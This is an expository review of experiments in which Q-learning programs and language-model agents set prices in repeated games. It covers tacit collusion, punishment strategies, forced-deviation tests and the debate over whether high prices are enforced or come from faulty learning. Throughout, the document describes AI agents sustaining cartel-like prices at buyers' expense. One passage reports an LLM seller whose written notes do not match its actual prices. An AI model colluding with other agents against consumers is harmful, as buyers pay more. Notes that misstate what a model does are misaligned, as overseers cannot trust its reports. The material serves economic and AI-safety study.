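# Experiments on norms, sanctions and collusion among AI agents

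## Enforcement, collusion and the games used to study them

For close to two decades, economists and computer scientists have put software agents into repeated games to see whether they cooperate, and what sustains cooperation when each agent could gain by cheating. Early agents were small programs that learned by trial and error. Later ones were neural networks trained in simulated worlds, and many recent experiments use large language models that read a description of a situation and pick an action. The games are simplified models of markets, shared resources and exchanges of favours. Cooperation here means roughly what it does in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), where agents cooperate when their actions bring mutual benefit although each could gain at the others' expense. An agent cheats when it takes that gain.

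This work has two motivations. Economists worry that pricing software will keep prices high without any agreement between the firms that use it. They call this tacit collusion, in which the threat of retaliation keeps competitors from undercutting one another. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, so tacit collusion is hard for the law to address. Some people who think about much more powerful AI see promise in the same capacity for retaliation. If AI systems of similar power can punish one another for cheating, perhaps no single system can do as it likes.

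### The argument from human equals

That hope borrows from an account of how people came to cooperate. The African great apes live in hierarchies, and so do most human societies of the last five thousand years. The anthropologist Boehm argues in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that before about twelve thousand years ago human bands were basically egalitarian, and stayed so because the weaker members combined against anyone who tried to dominate them. Lecture notes on Boehm from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville list the means: cool greetings, ridicule, open disobedience, ostracism, desertion, expulsion and, at the extreme, execution. Weapons helped because they let a group kill a strong man at little risk to any one member. Boehm concedes that nobody can observe Paleolithic politics directly and that his account relies on triangulation.

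Groups that still exist provide firmer evidence. *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (Ostrom, 2000) reviews field studies of groups such as farmers who share irrigation canals and fishers who share a fishing ground. Ostrom reports that in every known self-organised arrangement that has lasted for generations, the users put effort into watching and sanctioning one another. Most of these groups use graduated sanctions, starting with a penalty that is often so small that breaking the rule would still be worthwhile. This first penalty is meant to show the offender that others noticed, and everyone else that somebody is checking. Keeping it light also allows for honest mistakes and for people in real difficulty. Penalties increase with each repeat offence, and offenders may finally have to leave. The prospect of these larger penalties provides most of the deterrence.

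The writer David Brin has applied the idea to AI. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, complains that most experts picture future AI as a corporate slave, a spreading blob or one all-powerful system, and he proposes accountable individual AIs instead. His *Wired* essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, argues that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs that lie or cheat, so people should set them to compete and to inform on one another. He says this requires each AI to have a separate identity, with a name and an address in the real world.

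Even if AIs turn out to be capable of all this, the analogy is incomplete, because in the human cases the punishers were also the victims. Foragers ganged up on a bully because he was bullying them, and irrigators fine the neighbour who takes their water. These groups protect their own members, and Ostrom's first design principle for a lasting arrangement is a clear boundary between members and outsiders. Boehm notes that the equality of foragers often applied more to men than to women. AI agents might therefore discipline one another very effectively without helping people at all, if they did not treat harming people as cheating.

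Any experiment that is supposed to bear on the hope thus raises two questions:

- Do the agents enforce cooperation on one another, so that cheating does not pay?
- Does the cooperation benefit anyone outside the group of agents, such as buyers, suppliers or the people the agents work for?

### Cooperation, norms and enforcement

Cooperation refers to what agents do. A norm is a regular behaviour plus shared expectations about it. Ostrom defines social norms as shared understandings about which actions are obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Enforcement occurs when other agents respond to cheating in a way that makes it unprofitable, whatever rule or motive produces the response.

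Norms, enforcement and cooperation can occur separately. A traveller who tips a waiter he will never meet again follows a norm that nobody present enforces. Two pricing programs can respond to each other's price cuts so harshly that cutting is always unprofitable, even if neither program represents a price cut as wrong. A language-model agent may share its tokens only because training made it generous, and the sharing could then collapse once a less generous agent joins the group.

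Experimenters first see a level, such as an average price or an average contribution, and it looks much the same in all these cases. Calvano and colleagues discuss an experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs held output down, which pushes prices up, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But output was even lower when the programs were short-sighted and had no memory of earlier moves, and so could not punish a rival for what it did last period. Calvano and colleagues suspect that these programs had merely failed to learn a good strategy. The difference between collusion and failure to learn matters in practice because a firm would soon replace software that prices badly but has good reason to keep software that colludes well.

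The same problem arises with contributions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven language-model agents contributed tokens to a common pot. Agents that had joined an institution with sanctions could then reward or punish one another. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, and the ratio of punishment to reward was only 0.06. The contribution figure doesn't show whether the fear of losing rewards kept contributions up or whether these agents would have given just as much with no sanctions of any kind.

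Enforcement can be very strong even when the record shows no punishment, because a threat that works rarely has to be carried out.

A forced-deviation test avoids both mistakes. The experimenter takes control of one agent, makes it cheat for a period, hands control back, and then measures how the others respond and whether the cheater ended up better off than if it had not cheated. Calvano and colleagues ran this test on their pricing programs. Without such a test or a substitute for it, "cartel-like outcome" is the safer description of prices or profits near the monopoly level, because it leaves their cause open.

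### The pricing game and the cartel condition

In the standard pricing game two sellers set prices at the same moment, period after period, and each can see what the other charged before. Buyers choose between the two products and an outside option, which is to buy neither. The usual model of their choice is logit demand, in which the share of buyers who take product i is

exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) ÷ [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

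Here p is a product's price, a is its quality, and a₀ is the appeal of the outside option. μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. When μ is close to zero, nearly everyone takes the better deal. When it is larger, a seller can charge more than its rival and still keep customers. Each seller's profit is its share of buyers times the difference between its price and its unit cost.

Calvano and colleagues set the unit cost at 1, quality at 2, the outside option at 0 and μ at 0.25. The profits in the table below follow from those parameters. At the Nash price, which is the competitive benchmark, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price maximises the two sellers' joint profit.

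| Situation | Own price | Own share of buyers | Own profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Nash price | 1.47 | 47% | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 36% | 0.337 |
| Cheating on a rival that charges the monopoly price | 1.66 | 62% | 0.412 |
| Charging the monopoly price while the rival cheats | 1.92 | 22% | 0.201 |

Researchers often convert profits to an index where 0 is the Nash profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. With these parameters, an average profit of 0.28 gives an index of about 0.5.

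The table shows that undercutting raises a seller's profit from 0.337 to 0.412 for one period, while the seller that kept to the agreement earns less than it would under open competition. Whether this gain tempts a seller to cheat depends on what happens afterwards and how much weight the seller gives to future profit. Economists express that weight as a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of the next period's profit relative to this period's.

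Suppose that both sellers charge the monopoly price until one of them cheats, and charge the Nash price for ever after. The textbook name for this is a grim-trigger strategy. A seller that never cheats collects the cartel profit in every period, which is worth (cartel profit)/(1 − δ) today. A seller that cheats now collects the cheating profit once and the Nash profit from then on, worth (cheating profit) + δ × (Nash profit)/(1 − δ). Staying in the cartel is at least as good when

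δ ≥ (cheating profit − cartel profit) ÷ (cheating profit − Nash profit)

The numerator is the one-period gain from cheating, and the denominator is the drop in the cheater's profit once the punishment begins. Using one more decimal place than the table gives a threshold of (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues also put it at about 40 percent.

They set δ at 0.95 in their main experiments, far above the threshold. At that value, the cartel is worth 6.75 to each seller and cheating on it is worth about 4.65. Even a short price war followed by a return to the cartel price would deter cheating, because one period at the Nash price costs the cheater a discounted 0.109, more than the 0.074 it gained.

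A cartel can hold together when the condition is met, but it may not form, because charging the Nash price forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. The condition may be most useful for designing a control. If sellers with a discount factor of zero still charge high prices, fear of punishment cannot be the reason. Calvano and colleagues ran their programs with low discount factors partly to check for this.

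Punishing a rival in this game also costs a seller fairly little profit. Once a seller expects its rival to charge the Nash price, its most profitable reply is to charge the Nash price too, so self-interest alone keeps the price war going, which is a large difference from the next game.

### The public goods game and what people do in it

In a public goods game each of N players receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common project. The payoff of each player is

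endowment − contribution + (multiplier × total contributions)/N

with a multiplier greater than 1 and smaller than N. Because it is greater than 1, the group as a whole is richest when everyone contributes everything. Because it is smaller than N, each player gets back less than one token for every token it puts in, and does best by contributing nothing.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, the economists Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens and multiplied contributions to a shared project by 1.6, so each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24.

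They had 112 students play ten periods of this game and ten periods of a version with a second stage, in which players saw what each member had contributed and could assign one another punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the period by ten percent and cost the punisher tokens, from 1 for a single point to 30 for ten. A sanction that reduces the punisher's own payoff is called costly punishment. People who cared only about money, and knew that everyone else did too, would not buy points in the last period and, reasoning backward, would not buy them in earlier periods either.

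The students did buy punishment points, and contributions rose. When group membership changed at random every period, the average contribution was 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, it was 7.5 without punishment and 17.0 with it, and 82.5 percent of these players contributed all their tokens in the last period of the version with punishment. Players received more points the further their contributions fell below the average of the others in their group. In the fixed groups, those who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than that average received a mean of 6.8 points, which removed about two thirds of their earnings for the period.

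When punishment became available halfway through a session, contributions jumped in the first period, before anyone had paid a fine. The possibility of punishment was already affecting behavior, which bears on the problem of invisible threats.

Fehr and Gächter say people paid to punish free riders because they were angry at them. Punishment needs some such motive because the punisher bears the cost while the whole group shares the gain. Each member therefore has an incentive to leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free riding. Ostrom concludes from experiments like these that groups contain some "willing punishers" alongside selfish players and those who cooperate as long as others do. Experiments are needed to find out whether a population of AI agents contains any willing punishers.

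### Shared stocks and donations

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one person takes from it is gone for the others. Fisheries, pastures and irrigation water are common examples. In experiments, the resource is a stock that regrows unless the players overharvest it. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left at the end of a season doubles, up to that limit. If five fishers take 10 tonnes each, 50 remain and the lake is full again next season. If one of them takes 30 while the others take 10 each, only 30 remain and the stock recovers to 60. The five can then take no more than 6 tonnes each without shrinking the stock further.

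Overfishing leaves fewer fish for later periods, unlike cheating in the public goods game, where every period starts afresh. Fishers who retaliate by overfishing punish the cheater but also deplete the lake. Fines and exclusion avoid this, but somebody has to organise them. Ostrom points out that making and changing the rules is the same kind of collective problem as overfishing, since everyone benefits from good rules whether or not they helped to write them.

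In the donor game, one player (the donor) may give up some amount x, and the other (the recipient) then gets more than x. In the version that Vallinder and Hughes gave to language-model agents, the recipient gets 2x. Players alternate between the roles, so if everyone gives 4 units whenever it is their turn, each gives up 4, receives 8 in the following round and comes out 4 ahead. A player who receives but never gives does better still. Vallinder and Hughes arranged the pairs so that no two agents met more than once, which rules out returning a favour directly. The donor does get information about how the recipient has treated others, so cooperation has to depend on reputation rather than long acquaintance.

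The natural sanction in this game is to refuse a donation to an agent known to be stingy. The punisher loses nothing immediately and keeps the x it would have donated. But a third party who sees only the refusal may mistake the punisher for a stingy agent and refuse to donate to it in turn. Unusually, the second-order free riders in this game are the most generous agents. They donate to everyone, including stingy agents, and so leave the punishing to others. If they become numerous enough, stinginess becomes advantageous again.

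### Whose cooperation is it?

A cartel is cooperation among sellers at the buyers' expense. With the same pricing parameters, 94 percent of potential buyers buy one of the two products at the Nash price, but only 73 percent do at the monopoly price. Under logit demand, consumer surplus, the standard measure of how much better off buyers are than they would be without the products, falls from 0.715 to 0.327 per period. The buyers lose 0.388 and the two sellers together gain 0.229, so more than a third of what the buyers lose goes to nobody.

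Sellers who collude succeed by their own standards, and a forced-deviation test that found reliable punishment would only show how robust their collusion was. There are examples in human groups too. Fehr and Gächter argue that punishment of free riders is common outside the laboratory, and they mention workers on piece rates who punish colleagues for violating the group's production quota. The quota may well suit the workers, but the employer has no say in it. Vallinder and Hughes, who otherwise favour cooperation between AI agents, add in a footnote that nobody would want such agents to collude against humans.

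Of the four games, only the pricing game has outsiders built in, because its demand formula represents the buyers. In the basic public goods game and donor game, the payoffs cover only the players, so the design makes more cooperation look better. The common-pool game is similar unless the experimenter also counts the people who eat the fish. Scores in these three games don't measure effects on outsiders unless an experimenter adds some.

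## Q-learning pricing programs and the dispute over punishment

In the best-known experiment on tacit collusion between programs, Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs play the pricing game against each other. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs for each action in each situation and updates it by trial and error. The programs had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate, but they ended up charging well above the Nash price. Critics mostly accept that the prices were high but dispute whether the threat of punishment kept them there.

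### How the programs learn

Each seller chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 (just below the Nash price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price). A program remembers only the two prices charged in the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, so its table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells, one for each price in each situation. Each cell starts with the discounted profit that its price would earn against a rival that picks prices at random.

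After charging price a in situation s, the program sees its profit π and the new situation s′, and it changes a single cell:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in situation s′]

The learning rate α determines how much one new experience counts. It was 0.15 in the main experiment, and the discount factor δ was 0.95.

The formula has no term for punishment, but the values in the table can still reflect a rival's threat to punish. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price. Keeping that price earns 0.34 now and leads to a situation worth 6.75. Undercutting earns 0.41 now, but if the rival tends to respond with its own cut, the next situation is worth less, say 6.2. The cell for the high price then moves toward 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.75, or about 6.75, while the cell for the cut moves toward 0.41 + 0.95 × 6.2, or 6.30. The program keeps its price high because its past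 cuts led to situations worth less.

To gain that experience, the program has to try prices that look bad. In period t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise picks the price with the highest value in its table. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so the program chooses at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million. Through random choices alone, it visits each cell of the table about 20 times.

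Two such programs are not guaranteed to settle, because each is learning about a rival that keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues treated a session as settled once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all sessions settled, taking from 400,000 to several million periods. A shop that repriced every five minutes would need more than nine years to complete a million periods. However, profits began to rise long before the programs settled.

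### High prices and the forced price cut

The profit index averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. Only about a quarter of the pairs in the main experiment settled on one common price. The rest charged two different prices or repeated a short cycle of prices.

| Market | Profit index after settling |
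|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, one with a unit cost of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| Two sellers, one with a unit cost of 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Two sellers, small random shifts in demand | 0.80 |
| Two sellers, larger random shifts in demand | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.35 | 0.16 |

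Part of the drop with three and four sellers occurs because the table grows to about 50,000 cells with three and 750,000 with four, so the same amount of exploration visits each cell far less often. With more exploration, three sellers reached almost 0.75. When costs were unequal, joint profit would have been highest if the lower-cost seller took most of the market, but the programs settled on prices that gave the higher-cost seller a disproportionate share of the gain. The experiments did not include lasting cost shocks to a single firm. Such shocks might well make collusion harder, because a rival can't easily tell whether a price cut is cheating or a response to lower costs.

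The last row of the table is a control. Sellers that care so little about the future have no reason to fear punishment, and they charged close to the competitive price. Sellers with no memory, which cannot punish, did too. (Simply rounding the Nash price up to the next price on the grid gives an index of about 0.12, so 0.16 is very low.)

The forced-deviation test started from pairs of programs whose prices had settled, most commonly at 1.78 for both. Regardless of the size of the cut the experimenters forced on one program, the other responded in the next period by cutting its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, still above the Nash price of 1.47. The first program, now setting its own price again, charged slightly more than its rival. Both then raised their prices step by step, and the punishment was mostly over after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's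 discounted profit by three to four percent, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

After a small forced price cut, both programs cut further in the next period, which they would not do if they were simply drifting back to their usual prices. Across learning settings, harsher punishment also went with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. The programs never learned grim-trigger strategies. While they are still experimenting, one of them soon cuts its price by accident, and a grim-trigger pair would then be stuck at low prices. A pair can keep prices high during this phase only if it can raise them again after such cuts.

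Timo Klein (2021) obtained similar results in a market where two Q-learners take turns setting prices, each keeping its price fixed while the other moves. When they had few prices to choose from, they learned to hold a high price and to punish cuts. With more prices available, they more often fell into cycles in which they undercut each other until one jumped back to a high price. Calvano and colleagues object to this kind of design because software can change prices very quickly, and because committing to a price may itself make coordination easier.

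### Does a price war prove punishment?

The most detailed attack comes from den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*. They rebuilt the experiment with only two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price, so that they could list every strategy. A program then has four situations to respond to and 16 possible strategies. Three of these are equilibria when both sellers use them:

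- Always charge the low price.
- Grim trigger.
- Win-stay, lose-shift: charge the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, and the low price if they differed.

Only two strategies punish cheating: grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Of 1,000 pairs of sellers, 41 percent ended up in win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4 percent in grim trigger. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so a good part of the high pricing in this small model was not supported by a collusive equilibrium.

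The small model also explains why learning takes so long. While a rival sets most of its prices at random, punishing it is pointless, because it will soon cut its price again by accident. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the share of random choices has fallen below 29 percent. Even then, both programs must happen to choose the high price together and start preferring it at about the same time. When den Boer and colleagues made random choices fade ten times faster, the share of pairs that ended in one of the two punishing equilibria fell from 46 to 16 percent. When they made them fade a hundred times faster, it fell to 1 percent.

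They also constructed a pair of strategies, for sellers A and B, that passes the forced-deviation test without being an equilibrium. If A undercuts, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. A loses by undercutting as long as δ is above 0.27, so the episode looks like cheating followed by punishment. But if B undercuts, A keeps charging the high price, so B could keep undercutting forever.

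This is a good reason to test both sellers, but it seems less damaging to the original experiment than its proponents suggest. The two programs in that experiment started out identical, so the choice of which one had to cut its price was arbitrary. If a forced cut is profitable for one seller in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, the same should hold for the other, which means a cut can be profitable for at least one of them in at most about a tenth of sessions.

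A related worry is that the programs' response may not be specific to undercutting. Den Boer and colleagues want experimenters to test permanent price changes and price increases as well as one-period cuts. They also cite Epivent and Lambin (2022), who found pricing patterns in similar programs that suggest a failure to compete. Calvano and colleagues' map of one settled pair gives this objection some support. From any combination of prices other than the settled one, prices first fell and then rose again, even when a seller had raised its price. Such a response may still deter undercutting, but it looks more like a routine for returning to the usual prices than retaliation against cheats.

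Another objection is that the programs earn almost all of their discounted profit while still choosing prices almost entirely at random. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 165 periods, when this random pricing takes place, adds less than 0.1 percent to a firm's discounted profit. Random pricing earns 0.28 per period, an index of about 0.5, because most of the original grid lies above the Nash price. On a grid centred on the Nash price, it earns 22 percent less than the Nash profit. The settled programs' index of 0.85 on the original grid therefore looks less impressive when the baseline is 0.5, the approximate score of a program that has learned nothing, instead of 0.

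Den Boer and colleagues also doubt that a sensible firm would choose Q-learning. They tested it against Exp3, a standard method that gives more weight to prices that have earned well and ignores what the rival charged. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners scored 0.49 each on an index of discounted profit. A firm that switched to Exp3 scored 0.62 and lowered its Q-learning rival's score to 0.26. At a discount factor of 0.95, the choice made hardly any difference.

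These scores, however, cover the learning period. For a firm with a discount factor of 0.9999, only about the first 85,000 periods matter, and after that many the Q-learner still picks its price at random more than 70 percent of the time, so Exp3 was beating a program that was only partly trained. The comparison is a strong argument against deploying an untrained Q-learner in a real market, but it is little guide to how two Q-learners that had finished learning would fare against a newcomer.

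### High prices from faulty learning

If programs can reach high prices without punishing each other, something else must stop them from undercutting. Most critics argue that the programs fail to learn when undercutting would be profitable. A Q-learner updates only the table entry for the price it charged. It may try a low price while its rival is also pricing low, and earn little. If the rival later raises its price, the low price would become very profitable, but the table still holds the old estimate, and a program that has almost stopped exploring may never correct it.

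Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared this kind of updating, which they call asynchronous, with synchronous updating, where the program also works out what each of the other prices would have earned. When programs gave no weight to future profits, so that no threat could influence them, perfect synchronous updating led to competitive prices. In the same market, asynchronous updating led to markedly higher prices. Den Boer and colleagues take this to mean that a little more intelligence can undo the high prices. They report a similar finding by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2022), whose more sophisticated programs moved to competitive prices instead of colluding more firmly.

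Banchio and Mantegazza (2023), in *Adaptive Algorithms and Collusion via Coupling*, analysed learning programs mathematically and found that two sellers' stale estimates can also become linked, so that both return to the profitable high price at about the same time although neither is punishing the other. The link disappears if the programs learn about all their options at similar rates. Synchronous updating makes them do so, which fits the finding of Asker and colleagues.

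*Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), by the team behind the original experiment, replies to this criticism. It grants that Q-learning programs sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design, but argues that genuine collusion also occurs, and that the rate and manner of exploration strongly influence which of the two an experimenter sees. The reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because a high price can't be classed as genuine or spurious collusion until somebody has checked how thoroughly the program explored and what would happen to a seller that undercut it.

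Both routes can occur in the same simulated market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, gave Q-learners private information about an asset and let them trade on it. As a group, such traders earn the most if each trades cautiously, because aggressive trading reveals what they know and moves the price against them. In markets with little random trading by others, the programs learned to hold back and to retaliate when the price moved as if someone had traded too aggressively. In markets with a lot of random trading, the price was too noisy for retaliation to work, but profits were still above the competitive level. There, an unlucky aggressive trade left a program with a low estimate of what such trades earn, and it stopped making them without testing them enough to correct the estimate. All the programs had this bias, so they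 all became cautious, and an observer could not distinguish this from the retaliation case by profits alone.

### Programs that punish themselves

Another weakness of the forced price cut is that the cheater regains control afterwards, so its own later prices help determine whether the cut was profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021), a preliminary draft, reports an extreme case in which each program saw only its own last price, so neither could react to the other. Across 100 simulations, prices and profits were still closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level.

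When Courthoud forced one of these programs to cut its price, the rival kept its price unchanged, as it had to. The first program then cut its price even further before raising it again. Its profits rose during the forced cut and fell afterwards, just as they would have if the rival had punished it.

The explanation is again too little exploration. To discover that a low price would stay profitable over many periods, a program has to charge it at least twice in a row. Once random choices have become rare, the program almost never makes two in a row.

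Enforcement requires a response by another agent, so self-punishment doesn't qualify. A firm that installed different software could undercut a self-punishing program indefinitely. The result still matters for regulators, because these programs would have complied with a rule suggested by the economist Joseph Harrington. He had proposed that in this simple setting the law could prohibit programs that react to a rival's past prices.

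Courthoud then reset the exploration of one program and let it learn again against a rival whose strategy stayed fixed. The retrained program found a more profitable strategy, both when the sellers could not see each other's prices and when they could, as in the original experiment. Against a rival that always charged the Nash price, it found nothing better. Courthoud proposes retraining as a test for collusion. But a rival that punished deviations enough to make them unprofitable would also leave the retrained program nothing to exploit, so the test would detect high prices backed by too little punishment and miss the most solid collusion.

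The retraining result is also hard to reconcile with a calculation by Calvano and colleagues. For each settled pair, they held one program's strategy fixed and found the best reply to it, including replies that unfold over many periods. In about half of the sessions, both programs were already playing a best reply. On average, a program's profit was only 0.2 percent below the best possible. The results may differ because Courthoud's baseline had five prices instead of fifteen and more intense competition between the products.

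The calculation answers the self-punishment problem better than the forced price cut does. At these prices, undercutting a rival that didn't respond would be very profitable. If even the best deviation gains almost nothing, the rival's response must be removing the profit.

### High prices with neither threat nor mistake

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that sellers can keep prices high without fearing punishment or missing an opportunity. The debate so far assumes that one or the other must be the reason. In their model, one seller uses a no-regret program, such as Exp3, which over time earns nearly as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. The other seller then picks a pricing rule that does well against that program, and this rule may ignore the first seller's prices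 altogether.

Suppose, as a simple case, that costs are zero, the monopoly price is 1 and all buyers take the cheaper offer. The second seller draws a new price at random every period. The chance that it charges more than p is 0.37/p, for any p from 0.37 up to just below 1, and in 37 percent of periods it charges exactly 1. If the first seller charges p, it makes a sale with probability 0.37/p and earns 0.37 on average, whatever p is, so it gains nothing by pricing low. Slightly changing the second seller's odds makes a price just under 1 the first seller's best choice. Once it settles there, buyers pay about 0.74 on average, whereas ordinary competition would have driven the price close to zero.

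Neither program contains a threat, but the second seller would not gain by switching to a steady, slightly lower price, because the no-regret program would learn to undercut it. This arguably counts as enforcement, since the other seller's response makes the switch unprofitable. The response is ordinary profit-seeking, though, and a regulator would find no rule about punishing rivals in either program.

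### Programs and people in the same market

People also collude tacitly when they set prices, so a high profit index doesn't show that software makes collusion worse. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and Q-learners into the same simplified market. It has 60 buyers, each willing to pay up to 4 for one unit, and they all buy from the seller with the lowest price. Sellers have no costs and choose a whole number from 0 to 5 as their price. The competitive benchmark is a price of 1, and the monopoly price is 4. The human sellers played three games, each against new opponents. Every round had a 5 percent chance of being the last, which corresponds to the programs' discount factor of 0.95.

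| Average market price | People, game 1 | People, game 2 | People, game 3 | Q-learners after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.14 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three sellers | 1.57 | 1.95 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

Two programs colluded better than two people in every game. With three sellers, the programs had an advantage only over beginners, and by the third game there was no detectable difference. In the two-seller markets, each buyer would have kept a surplus of 3 at the competitive price, but kept 1.16 when the sellers were experienced humans and 0.03 when they were programs. Werner compares the two-seller result to data from German petrol stations, where margins rose once both stations in a local market had adopted pricing software.

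The programs had far more practice than the human sellers, who played 53 rounds in total. The two-seller programs reduced their random exploration so slowly that after 460 million periods they would still have picked one price in a hundred at random. Werner chose these settings because they produced the best-performing program, which a firm would presumably choose too, and reports similar comparisons with people for other settings. Across the whole range of settings, though, 53 percent of three-seller strategies amounted to always charging the competitive price.

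This market is small enough that the strategies can be read directly. The best-performing program used a version of win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the previous period, and otherwise charged 1. With two sellers, this rule makes cheating unprofitable. Each seller earns 120 per period at the monopoly price of 4. A seller that cheats by charging 3 takes the whole market and earns 180, a gain of 60. In the next period both charge 1 and earn 30 each, which costs the cheater 90, or 85.5 after discounting.

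With three sellers, the same punishment is too mild to deter cheating. Each seller earns only 80 at the monopoly price, so cheating gains 100, while one period at a price of 1 costs 57 after discounting. Punishment at that price has to last at least two periods to work. Many of the better three-seller programs learned longer punishments, but these were often peculiar price sequences that fitted only their training partners.

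Werner found that undercutting was unprofitable in 81.4 percent of two-seller runs and 62.7 percent of three-seller runs. At the same settings, Werner classified 38 percent of the three-seller strategies as myopic, with no punishment to support the price.

### Which claims of punishment survive

There is still fairly good evidence that when two Q-learners explore thoroughly and learn together, each often ends up with a strategy that makes undercutting unprofitable for the other. The best-reply calculation supports this, as do the low prices set by sellers that could not punish or had no incentive to avoid punishment, and self-punishment does not explain either result.

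Calvano and colleagues go too far in their stronger claim that such programs "systematically learn to play collusive strategies". In the two-price model, fewer than half of the pairs learned such strategies. Adding a third seller weakens enforcement, and in the market where a seller entered and left at random, punishments were mild and cheating was profitable in a sizable share of cases.

Even the enforcement that does develop seems to be specific to one partner rather than a general rule against undercutting. When the experimenters paired settled programs with new opponents that had learned in other sessions, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The new pairs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but they had to relearn their prices and punishments.

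## Language models that set prices against copies of themselves

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model needs no training in the market, because its makers have already trained it on large amounts of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had copies of one model set prices against each other and found that they too charged more than the Nash price. The main results are now dated, since they come from GPT-4 runs in December 2023 and January 2024. The August 2026 version of the paper adds runs with a newer model, and several other teams have repeated or adapted the experiment. Firms have also begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods.

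### How a prompted seller works

Nothing inside a prompted model changes during the game. Instead, the model receives a new text each period, which contains:

- its instructions, with long-run profit as the top priority
- the unit cost, and a price that no customer would exceed
- both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods, with its own sales and profits
- two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights, which it wrote in the previous period

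The model replies with reasoning, new notes and a price. It is not told the demand formula or that its rival is a program, and the sellers can communicate only through their prices.

The model retains nothing between calls, so its only memory is its notes and the price history. When Fish and colleagues made GPT-4 the only seller in a market, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased the notes between periods.

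They also used the single-seller market to screen models. Of five models, only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 ended two of its three runs by refusing the task. This screening is useful because a model that can't price competently on its own may charge odd prices against a rival for no strategic reason.

The two-seller market has the same demand and cost parameters as the Q-learning experiment but 100 times as many buyers. Each seller therefore earns 22.3 per period at the Nash price and 33.75 at the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues also varied the currency unit, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers. (Prices and profits below are in the original unit.)

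In an example from their appendix, two sellers opened at 1.50 and 3.75, and by period 8 both charged 1.85. Each earned 33.35, about 1 percent less than the monopoly profit. A seller's notes evidently do not always match what it does. One seller recommended in its notes pricing 0.25 to 0.50 below the rival, although its own price had stayed within 0.05 of the rival's for three periods.

### Two wordings, two price levels

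In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed only in their closing lines. In the profit wording, they told the model to explore different strategies but added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the undercutting wording, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither wording mentions retaliation or cooperation. They ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each wording and averaged the results over the last 50 periods.

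Both wordings led to prices above the Nash price of 1.47. With the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, which gives a profit index of 0.55. With the profit wording, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The profit wording also led to higher prices when demand fluctuated randomly.

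The hint about undercutting gave the model no new information. When asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, the model answered yes in all 20 trials with each wording.

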